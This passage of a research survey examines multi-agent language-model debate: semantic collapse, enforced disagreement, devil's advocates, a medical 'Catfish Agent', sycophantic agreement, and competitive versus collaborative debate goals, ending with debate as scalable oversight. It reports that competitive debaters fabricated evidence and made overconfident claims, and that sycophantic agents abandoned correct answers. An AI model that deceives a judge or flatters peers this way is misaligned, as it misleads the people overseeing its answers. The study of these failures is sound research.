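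It is unclear how much of the gain came from combining models. Chen and colleagues did not test groups made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude Sonnet 4, and either might have produced more varied proposals than DeepSeek-V3 did. They also did not compare the mixed groups with the same three models writing proposals separately. Working separately would be cheaper and might produce even more variety, since no agent could follow another's lead.

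In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that conversations between agents remain narrow even when nothing pushes the agents to agree. Three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal, under a prompt that placed them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The researchers used embeddings to track how far each conversation moved from its starting point and how much the conversations differed from each other.

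The agents kept using new words, but the content of their conversations stayed close to where it began. In a separate analysis of word use, the estimated effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.4 early on to 1.6 near the end. Reddit discussions that began from the same questions and covered the same amount of text moved further from their starting points, with an average distance of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the agents' conversations.

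Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of remedy, and none reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense. The remedies included more random word choice, different personas, instructions not to repeat earlier topics, larger groups, and unrelated passages inserted every 30 rounds. Training a model to say something different from what came before made separate conversations less alike, but only because each degenerated into a different kind of nonsense.

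One of the remedies, a mixed group with one agent each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft, did not significantly increase variety either. This is limited evidence against mixing, because the mixed group had only three conversations of 200 rounds each, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Kong and colleagues describe the comparison with the single-model groups as exploratory.

The range of each conversation narrowed, but different models moved in different directions on several measures, such as emotional warmth, and a classifier could still tell which model had written a passage late in a conversation. A single model continuing from its own earlier output levelled off in a similar way, so the narrowing may happen because models build on whatever is already in their prompts, whether or not a peer wrote it.

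The drift that Kong and colleagues observed matters more for long-running groups that have to keep producing new ideas than for debates about exam questions, which last a few rounds and should end in agreement if the agents have found the right answer. Choosing different models doesn't guarantee that a long-running group will stay varied. A designer can preserve more of the models' initial differences by collecting their ideas before they read each other's.

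## Enforced disagreement

Enforced disagreement means instructing at least one agent to object to the group's current answer, even if it would otherwise agree. This is meant to prevent premature consensus, since even agents running different models may not disagree on their own. A fair test compares the result with a vote that uses the same amount of compute, and with the same group when its critic is free to agree.

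The argument for enforced disagreement assumes that groups often settle on a wrong answer without looking for alternatives, and that an agent told to object will find the real fault when the answer is wrong. The agent will also object when the answer is right, so the other agents or the judge must be able to tell sound objections from invented ones.

The argument depends mostly on that last premise, because a compulsory objection is not itself evidence of an error. Suppose a group's answer is right 70% of the time, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When this critic objects, the answer is wrong with probability 0.18/0.25, or 72%, so the objection alone is a good reason to recheck the answer. If the critic must always object, the probability that the answer is wrong stays at 30% after an objection, and the group can learn only from the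 objection's content.

Dissent is authentic when an agent reaches it independently, for example because its reasoning led to a different answer, and assigned when the agent's instructions require it. A "critic" agent can produce either kind, depending on whether its instructions let it approve an answer.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Psychologists have compared authentic and assigned dissent in people. The idea that one dissenter can free a group from its consensus goes back to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people sometimes went along with a plainly wrong majority. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* reports that they did so much less when even one other member disagreed with the majority. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth adds that a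 lone dissenter has this effect even when mistaken.

Nemeth tested whether someone only playing the dissenter has the same effect, in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed a personal injury case by computer, each with three others whose messages the researchers had written in advance. All the participants favoured low compensation. For some, the other three agreed. For others, one of the three argued for a high award out of conviction. A third group read the same arguments from someone whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

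People who had faced the authentic dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original view, even though the technique is meant to make people question it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether devil's advocacy would work if the group knew that the advocate sincerely held the assigned view, and found that it did not. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants who faced an authentic dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate. This held whether participants knew that the advocate believed the assigned view, knew that the advocate did not, or did not know either way.

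Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right answer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a result closer to real decisions, from 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look mainly for information that supports the option they already prefer. This bias was reduced more when members really preferred different options than when a devil's advocate was appointed.

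An assigned objector may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Combining a devil's advocate with genuine disagreement may also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups make a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Groups that had both kinds of dissent were less inclined to persist with a losing choice. However, according to *Conflict in intensive care units*, meta-analyses find only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and a team's performance.

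Part of Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to a devil's advocate because they know that the person is acting and can't be won over. This may not apply to language models, because a harness can hide the instruction to object from the other agents, which then have no reason to treat the objection as an act. But hiding the instruction doesn't improve the objector's reasons for objecting.

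*Who Does What?* cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate in human groups deciding how far to rely on an AI's advice. When the model's main goal was to challenge the majority, it had little effect on how well the groups made that decision.

### Contradicting the first answer

Enforced disagreement among language models began as a remedy for a problem with single models. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, observed that a model asked to review its own answer rarely changes it. They called this problem "degeneration of thought", in which a model that is confident in an answer stops producing new ideas about the question, even if the answer is wrong.

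In one design, one debater answers the question and a second is told "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and must give its reasons and its own answer. A judge reads both sides after each round and ends the debate if it considers the question solved. After three rounds, it must choose an answer. The instruction assigns the second debater a side but doesn't reward it for winning. Game theorists analyse that incentive separately.

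One example is a puzzle about a circle that rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. A model working alone divides one circumference by the other and concludes that the small circle turns three times. When asked to reflect, it checks the division and gives the same answer. In the debate, the opposing debater points out that travelling around the large circle adds one more turn, which makes four, and the judge agrees.

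Liang and colleagues collected 200 such puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and tested several methods on them with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Method | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.0% |
| Reflection on its own answer | 27.5% |
| Majority vote | 29.5% |
| Debate with an assigned opponent | 37.0% |

The debate used about two and a half times as many tokens as one step-by-step answer. Its lead over the vote is large, but the puzzles suit the rule unusually well because the model's single answers were wrong 74% of the time, so an agent told to contradict the first answer was usually contradicting a mistake. On ordinary school mathematics, a step-by-step answer was right 70.2% of the time and the debate was right 73.8% of the time. Liang and colleagues compared the debate there only with single-agent methods, not with a vote.

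Even these early experiments suggested that debaters could disagree too much. On a task of translating ambiguous Chinese sentences, Liang and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, ranging from full consensus to disagreement on every point. Good results required some disagreement, but the most extreme instructions, which led debaters to oppose each other 98.8% of the time, did not produce the best translations. Forcing a debate to continue after the judge would have ended it also made translations worse.

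Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, then rebuilt the procedure and tested it with GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, which covered medicine, science, commonsense, chess and a set of 50 of the puzzles. On average, the final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second debater contradicting right answers as well as wrong ones. They call this debater the "devil", although Liang and colleagues had called it the "angel" because they expected it to correct mistakes.

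Smit and colleagues next varied how much the second debater disagreed by adding the sentence "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to its prompt and changing X. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best settings raised accuracy by about 15%. On the full set of medical exam questions, setting X to 90 moved the procedure from the worst of the tested methods to the best, ahead of self-consistency. The same sentence improved the basic debate procedure by about 5% and made almost no difference to ChatEval.

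On the puzzles, by contrast, more disagreement led to higher accuracy. Smit and colleagues had turned them into questions with two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. If the first debater chooses the wrong answer, a debater that has to disagree must argue for the right one.

The 15% gain is not a reliable guide for other systems. Smit and colleagues chose the 90% setting on a subset of the medical questions they later used for the full test. It carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. These models are now old, and newer ones get far more medical exam questions right, which leaves an objector fewer mistakes to find. The lasting finding is that the best amount of disagreement depends on the task.

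Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* that debaters with different personas often still reason by the same method. An opponent that runs on the same model may therefore reject an answer without being any better at finding the right one.

### Agreeable and combative agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied the amount of disagreement in finer steps and with newer models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their eight personas range from the combative "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to the agreeable "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. The peacemaker's excessive agreeableness, or sycophancy, overlaps with conformity, which other researchers measure by how agents respond when peers hold a different answer.

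Yao and colleagues used three measures besides accuracy:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers debates that open with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share of these debates that do not end with every agent right.
- The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a right answer from one round to the next while the group disagrees.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 to 100, given by GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning for itself.

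On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher sycophancy scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy causes debates to fail. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because GPT-5-mini, which assigned the scores, was told to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. An agent that often gives up right answers for a peer's wrong ones would score highly almost by definition.

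The collapse rate was between 80% and 86% for pairs of agents on CommonsenseQA, but it counts a disagreement that never ends as a collapse. An agent that keeps a wrong answer raises the rate just as much as one that gives up a right answer to agree, so the rate alone can't show whether a group needs more disagreement or less.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. Yao and colleagues tried every combination of personas for two agents, including leaving one or both without a persona.

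| Accuracy on CommonsenseQA | Two Qwen agents | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Worst combination of personas | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| No personas | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Best combination of personas | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| No personas, with a judge | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen alone | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Very agreeable agents did worst, and the Qwen pair scored lowest when both agents were peacemakers. But the best personas added only 0.3 points for that pair and 1.1 for the mixed one. Even these gains are probably overestimated, because they come from the best of 45 and 81 combinations, respectively, tested on the same questions. Neither pair matched Qwen working alone with any combination. Adding a judge raised accuracy far more than any choice of personas, and making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

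Personas made more difference on MMLU-Pro, where the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points for the mixed pair. Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, because the best combinations were usually less agreeable overall but did not consist entirely of combative agents. One exception was the mixed pair on CommonsenseQA, which did best with two troublemakers.

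Their troublemaker is much milder than Liang and colleagues' opponent, since it may disagree but doesn't have to. The experiment is evidence against making agents too agreeable, but it provides little support for compulsory objections. Avoiding agreeableness improved the debates without a judge, but not enough to make them competitive with one good agent on this test.

### An objector in medical discussions

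A medical team that settles on the first plausible diagnosis may miss a dangerous one. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, looked for this kind of premature consensus in two existing systems of medical agents, MedAgents and MDAgents. They define silent agreement as reaching a final answer without any meaningful discussion, criticism or checking. It occurred on 61% to 89% of difficult questions, depending on the system and the dataset.

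Silent agreement was common, but these figures don't show that it caused many errors. MedAgents agreed silently on 64.0% of all MedQA questions and 61.9% of the ones it got wrong, so its silent answers were wrong slightly less often than its discussed ones. In the other three comparisons, silent agreement was 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points more common among wrong answers than overall. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant association between silent agreement and errors for both systems, but these differences are mostly small.

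One solution is the Catfish Agent, named after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving and alive. A moderator first grades the case as basic, intermediate or advanced, and the grade determines what the Catfish Agent does.

- In a basic case, the moderator makes a diagnosis alone. The Catfish Agent reviews the reasoning and comments only if it finds a meaningful problem.
- In an intermediate case, several specialists give opening diagnoses and discuss them. The Catfish Agent offers no opening diagnosis. It watches for weak reasoning or missed possibilities and challenges the specialists within an assigned field of medicine.
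- In an advanced case, teams of specialists work in sequence, each building on the previous team's report. The Catfish Agent can move between teams and choose its own speciality, and the team has to respond to its challenges.

The Catfish Agent adjusts the tone of each challenge to how strongly the group agrees. It asks gentle questions when agents are beginning to converge on thin evidence, and attacks their reasoning directly when they have agreed quickly and without criticism. An intermediate discussion ends if two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement, or when it reaches a round limit.

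In one advanced case, a woman with kidney disease and diabetes had high blood pressure despite taking two drugs. The specialists favoured replacing one of them with a newer medicine that protects the kidneys. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that this would not bring her blood pressure down enough and proposed adding amlodipine. The first team accepted this. The next team returned to the original plan, but the moderator considered the objection and chose amlodipine, the right answer. The objection worked because it named a specific fact about the patient that the proposed treatment didn't address.

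Wang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the design removed, using GPT-4o on difficult MedQA questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Silent agreement in intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 61.8% |
| Advising the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
| In the team discussion only | 44% | 33.3% |
| In both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| In both, adjusting its tone | 50% | 17.1% |

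The 14-point gain from the first row to the last is the best evidence that the objector helped, because nothing else in the system changed. The figures for silence are less comparable because each percentage covers a different set of cases. The moderator graded between 30 and 43 cases as intermediate, depending on the version.

Across nine sets of difficult medical questions, the full system with GPT-4o averaged 32.8%, compared with 25.3% for a vote among step-by-step answers. Wang and colleagues took the vote's scores from the benchmark's published results, so the two methods didn't have the same budget.

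The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. The benchmark uses subsets selected because models do badly on them, and GPT-4o working alone scored between 6% and 32%. Almost any rule that makes a group reconsider will help when its first answer is nearly always wrong. PubMedQA is the clearest example. Its questions have three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so random guessing would score about 33%. The vote scored 6%, and the system with the Catfish Agent scored 37%, its largest lead on any of the nine sets. On these questions, disrupting the consensus did little more than undo the effect of selecting questions that models get wrong.

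A clinic would mostly see cases where the group's first answer is right, and testing the Catfish Agent on such cases would show how many correct diagnoses it causes the group to abandon. It suits these cases better than Liang and colleagues' opponent because it can decide not to object, as it did in the kidney case when the second team met.

### Saying and choosing

An objector can change how a discussion reads without changing what anyone concludes. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) examined these two effects separately, using much more recent models. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

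Each agent first chose one of the survey's answers and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. On every later turn, it replied to a peer, reported how much it agreed with the peer's message, and stated its current choice and position. The harness passed on only the reply. On each turn, Qian gave the agent either a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position and not agree without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone.

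The instructions had a large effect on what agents said. Across groups, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies but only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. These self-reports generally matched the text of the replies. A separate model, which read the replies without seeing the self-reports or the instructions, gave the same rating as the agents in 82% to 92% of cases.

The instructions had far less effect on what agents chose. Depending on the group, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the agent's opening choice. On a typical turn in a two-agent debate, only 4% to 5% of agents switched.

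These results are compatible because agents can attack each other's reasons while sharing a conclusion. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys. Under a hostile instruction, Terra challenged Inkling's claims that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation, but neither agent changed its choice. Judging this debate by the amount of criticism would overestimate how much the agents had reconsidered.

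An agent can agree in a hostile tone, so Qian also ran a stricter test of enforced disagreement. In 300 cases taken from the mixed-model debates, Qian instructed one agent to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering, without telling its peer. Qian then compared the peer's response with what had happened at the same point in the original debate.

| | Original debate | Forced opposition |
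|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agrees | 52.3% | 0% |
| Peer replies with strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Peer replies with mild disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Peer changes its choice | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The forced objection mostly led to an objection in return, though it did reduce one model's support for its own reasons. When Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier statement on a seven-point scale, the rating fell from 6.76 to 5.54 after the forced argument, compared with 6.26 after the original reply. Inkling's ratings barely changed, and both models mostly kept their choices.

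The peer could not know that its opponent was acting, so these results can't have the cause that Nemeth proposed for people. Assigned and authentic dissent may still differ in their effects. Qian's counts imply that agents in the ordinary mixed-model debates switched after about 11% of the replies in which a peer mildly disagreed without being told to, compared with 7.7% after forced opposition. The two sets of debates are not matched, and authentic objections may arise on questions where the case for changing is better, which would itself be a reason to prefer them.

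Agents did change their minds when an objection persuaded them. When an agent reported strongly agreeing with a peer's mild objection, it switched every time in the groups with only GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed groups, though there were only 16 to 20 such turns in each. In one such turn, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had overlooked. Qian suggests that such discoveries are rare when all agents start with the same prompt and similar knowledge, and would be more common if they had different information.

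The questions are matters of opinion, so nobody can count corrections and subversions. An agent that keeps its view under attack may be stubborn, or it may have a good view and a weak opponent. Models may also hold firmer positions on social questions than on calculations, where a peer can point to a specific wrong step. Models do change their answers in debates about facts, as the overturned majorities in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* showed. Qian's experiment shows only that staged disagreement can leave conclusions unchanged.

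### How often and when to object

For questions with right answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for a round of debate, (1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*, also gives the change in accuracy from a compulsory objection. Here *p* is the probability that the challenged answer is right, *c* is the probability that an objection corrects a wrong answer, and *s* is the probability that it makes a right answer wrong. The formula explains much of the difference between these experiments.

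GPT-3.5 answered 26% of Liang and colleagues' puzzles correctly, so objecting would help there unless *s* was more than 2.8 times *c*. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly, objecting helps only if *s* is less than about 0.18 times *c*. An objector that argues equally well in both settings can therefore help on puzzles with tempting wrong answers and do harm on an ordinary exam.

Objecting less often does not turn a loss into a gain. Suppose the critic objects to a share *a* of wrong answers and a share *b* of right ones. The change in accuracy becomes

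(1 − *p*)*ac* − *pbs*.

For example, let *p* be 0.6, and let *c* and *s* both be 0.3.

| Critic | Wrong answers it objects to | Right answers it objects to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | −6.0 points |
| Objects at random | 10% | 10% | −0.6 points |
| Objects selectively | 50% | 10% | +4.2 points |

If the critic objects at random, making objections rarer reduces the harm only because the critic then has little effect. With these numbers, a gain requires a critic that objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Smit and colleagues' procedure outperformed methods with no objector when it used the 90% instruction, which suggests that the instruction did more than make objections rarer. The second debater may have chosen which answers to contradict, or it may have supported right answers with better reasons. In either case, the successful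 version nearly eliminated compulsory disagreement.

The value of *s* also depends on the judge. In 200 debates that Liang and colleagues ran with GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge, the judge sided with the objector 124 times and with the first debater 67 times. This preference helps when first answers are usually wrong, but on an easier test it would overturn many right answers.

The timing of an objection affects how likely the answer under attack is to be right. A group is most often correct when all its members agree, which is also when adding an objector seems most natural. If three agents are independently right 70% of the time on questions with two options, their unanimous answers are right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Objecting to a unanimous answer is therefore more promising when the agents are nearly identical than when they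 reached the answer independently.

An objection may also come too late to have much influence. In Qian's debates, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it would choose an average probability of 45.9% before it had stated an answer, and 93.0% on its next turn, when its own answer was in the prompt. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these increases to having stated an answer, not to the debate. A designer could therefore ask agents to consider the best case against each option before they commit to one. Research in medicine offers some support for this. *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that prompting doctors to weigh alternatives, instead of settling on the first plausible answer, improved their accuracy on cases that invite bias.

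Once agents have committed to an answer, an objection is most likely to correct an error if the other agents can check it, as when it identifies a wrong step in a calculation or a test result that the diagnosis doesn't explain. An agent required to object often has no such objection because the answer is right. Allowing it to report that it looked for a fault and found none avoids invented objections and makes the remaining ones informative. Compulsory dissent is easier to justify on tasks where past results show that first answers are usually wrong. On other tasks, a designer can use the objector only when something, such as low confidence, suggests that the answer needs another look.

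## Telling debaters to win, to agree or to inform

Debaters with opposite answers can still share a goal. Two doctors who favour different diagnoses, for example, may each try to win the argument, or they may both try to find out which diagnosis is right. Telling agents to object controls how much they disagree but not what they are trying to achieve, so their goal is a separate choice for the designer.

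Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compare three goals for debaters. In competitive debate, each debater tries to persuade a judge to choose its side. In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters try to agree. In collaborative debate, which the paper proposes, the debaters try to give the judge true information that hasn't yet come up in the discussion. Chen, Niu and colleagues classify the basic procedure of Du and colleagues as consensus-seeking, although its prompt doesn't ask agents to agree.

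Under the collaborative rule, two agents running different models answer separately, and if their answers match, the group gives that answer. If the answers differ, each agent defends its own while looking for points the other has missed, and a judge decides after reading the exchange. The rule should prevent debaters from misleading the judge and from dropping objections the judge needs. It is precise enough to test, and a fair test would compare it with the stronger of the two models working alone and with a vote on the same budget.

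### Why the goal might matter

Chen and colleagues use a model from game theory to analyse the three goals. In the model, a question has two possible answers, and the judge starts from the debaters' opening answers and reasoning. The judge is ideal, meaning that it knows how likely each message would be if either answer were right, and updates its beliefs accordingly. A message ten times as likely when the first answer is right multiplies the odds of that answer by ten, while a message equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

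A competitive debater's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side, so it gains as much from winning with a wrong answer as with a right one. Debaters can write anything without penalty, so each can argue the same way whether its answer is right or wrong. If both do, their messages carry no information about which answer is right, and the judge has good reason to ignore them. Once the judge ignores them, neither debater gains by writing something else. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium (in an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour). The judge is then right no more often than if it had read only the opening answers.

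The formal comparison scores competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two goals by their best. If both debaters know the right answer, competition would still fail in this model even at its best equilibrium. For any given judge, the debaters play a zero-sum game whose payoffs are the same whichever answer is right. All equilibria of such a game give each player the same chance of winning, so the judge picks a debater's side as often when it is wrong as when it is right. The result depends much more on the assumption that either side can say anything than on the choice of equilibrium.

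Seeking consensus fails for a different reason. In the model, the judge sees only the points that both debaters accept. Suppose two debaters are checking a response for errors, and their opening answers leave the judge with odds of 2 to 1 that there are none. Both accept that the arithmetic is right, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. One also points out that the response ignores a requirement, a message ten times as likely if there is an error as if there isn't. With that message, the judge would put the probability of an error at 77%. If the debaters drop the point because they can't agree on it, the judge puts the probability at 25% and reaches the opposite verdict.

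An ideal judge can't do worse by seeing the disputed points in a full transcript, because it can always ignore them. It does better whenever a point that agents seeking consensus would have dropped changes its verdict. This assumes that those agents would otherwise have written the same messages as agents seeking the truth.

In the collaborative version, a debater's payoff is the amount by which its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer. The formula for this is

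*I*(*Y*; *m* | *X*₀, *M*),

the information that message *m* gives about the right answer *Y* to someone who already knows the opening answers *X*₀ and the earlier messages *M*. An ideal judge can ignore anything useless, so extra messages never make its verdicts worse on average. Chen and colleagues say that any new information makes them better, which is slightly too strong. If a judge is 90% sure of an answer and a message moves it to either 85% or 95%, it gives the same verdict as before and is wrong just as often.

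The model assumes that debaters want to inform the judge, so the conclusion that collaboration can only help follows almost directly from the definitions. The result doesn't show that a prompt can produce such debaters. It also relies on an ideal judge, whereas a real judge can give too much weight to a message and end up worse off for having read it.

### Finding errors in model responses

Chen and colleagues tested the three goals mainly on RealMistake, a benchmark in which an agent decides whether a response from an older language model contains an error. The older model's three tasks were to write a maths problem that met a list of requirements, check a claim against evidence, and judge whether a question was answerable. The main experiments used 140 GPT-4 responses for each task, and about 62% of the responses contained an error.

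Different models missed different errors. A pair that pooled its knowledge perfectly, solving every item that either agent got right in its opening answer, would remove between 18% and 77% of the stronger agent's mistakes. Lucky guesses inflate this estimate, because with only two possible verdicts, even two agents guessing at random could remove half their mistakes.

The table shows average scores on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge where the protocol needed one.

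| Pair of models | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
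| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored 2 to 57 points below the stronger model in each pair working alone, mostly because it missed errors. A caption in the paper gives the loss as 14 to 45 points on four of the pairs, which doesn't match these scores. Collaborative debate scored highest of the three kinds of debate in every pair, but it was clearly better than the stronger model alone in only three pairs. In ten repeated runs with four of the pairs, it scored 0.6 to 2.6 points above consensus-seeking debate and 12 to 37 points above competitive debate.

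Collaborative debate also did better than votes with the same budget. At about 14,700 tokens, it outscored a vote among 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote that combined samples from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls, while the debate scored about 86. This is one of the few experiments in which discussion did better in an equal-compute comparison.

However, a program that said every response contained an error would score about 89 on F2, more than any method in the table, because most of the responses contain an error and F2 penalises false alarms only lightly. On F1, the same program would score about 77, and only one of the six collaborative pairs did clearly better. The experiment is good evidence that competition made verdicts worse, but weaker evidence that collaboration made them good.

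### What else the collaborative prompt changes

The collaborative debaters had more than a different goal. Their prompt also included three devices to keep them honest and help the judge weigh their claims:

- Debaters quote the text of the task, and the harness marks whether each quotation matches it exactly.
- Each debater audits itself by naming one way in which its argument could be wrong.
- Each debater states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and briefly justifies it.

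The prompt also tells debaters to give two to four checks that would settle the question, apply them to both sides, and state the opponent's strongest correct point.

Removing all three devices lowered the score only from 86.2 to 85.6 when Llama was the judge and GPT-4o-mini the other debater. Chen and colleagues conclude that the collaborative goal accounts for most of the advantage. But consensus-seeking debate between the same models scored 85.5, only 0.1 points below the version without the devices. The paper's discussion of this test gives consensus-seeking debate a score of 75.4, which does not match the paper's main results.

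The collaborative protocol also skips the debate when the opening answers agree, while the competitive protocol debates every item. This explains only part of the difference in their scores. The competitive protocol improved when it skipped the same items, but it still scored below the collaborative protocol, even when the collaborative agents debated every item.

A collaborative goal also cannot supply knowledge that the agents lack. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 in collaborative debate, compared with 82.2 for one copy working alone. Results on other tasks were mixed. With two small models and 16 calls per question, collaborative debate solved 20% of a set of only 30 competition maths problems, compared with 13% for a vote among the better model's answers. On GSM8K, voting scored 0.2 points higher than debate.

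The transcripts give clearer evidence that the goal affects what debaters write. Competitive debaters often fabricated evidence by misrepresenting what the task required. They also made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed" without good grounds. Consensus-seeking debaters tended to repeat each other almost word for word. A separate rater checked the claims made about disputed items and found the largest share of supported claims in collaborative debate and the largest share of contradicted claims in competitive debate.

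Swapping the judge also changed the average score by 22.9 points in competitive debate but by only 0.03 in collaborative debate, which suggests that collaborative debaters left less for the judge to resolve.

These debaters received different instructions but no reward for winning, agreeing or informing, so the experiments test prompts rather than the incentives in the theory.

### When competition helps the judge

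Competitive debate has done much better in experiments where the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Both debaters had the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

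| Judge's accuracy | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Competitive debate | 76% | 88% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. Debaters face an opponent that can expose misleading arguments, whereas a single adviser does not.

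These debates could avoid babbling because of the quotation tool. The theory assumes that either side can send any message, but a debater can't produce a verified quotation that isn't in the story. If the captain survives in the story, only the debater arguing for survival can quote a sentence that confirms it. Messages that are easier to send when they support the truth give the judge information, even if both debaters care only about winning.

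Khan and colleagues tested this by letting debaters send arguments, quotations or both. Judges were less accurate without quotations, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. But judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw arguments as well. The benefit therefore came from the evidence, and the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

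Voting is a poor alternative to debate in this setting, since a model that hasn't read the story can't find the answer by guessing more often. Giving the judge the story works better than debate. A model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it had read the story, compared with 76% when it followed a debate. Debate is more useful when the judge can't realistically read the source, for example because it is too long.

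*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks with and without hidden evidence. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On those tasks, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering without help, and giving the judge the article worked better still. On text tasks where the judge saw everything, debate significantly helped one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, and made no significant difference to another. The weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters did better without debate.

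RealMistake resembles the tasks without hidden evidence, because the judge sees the whole task and response. This may be why competitive debate did badly there, even though Chen and colleagues based their version on Kenton and colleagues' version. Exact quotations also help less when the judge already has the source. They prove that a requirement exists, but debaters can still argue whether the response meets it.

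### Knowing more than the judge

Evidence can also be hidden, in a looser sense, from a judge who understands the question less well than the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with any special documents, debate claims about little-known science and technology, such as the risks of mirror life. After reading a debate, people without expertise in the subject raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser did not help them.

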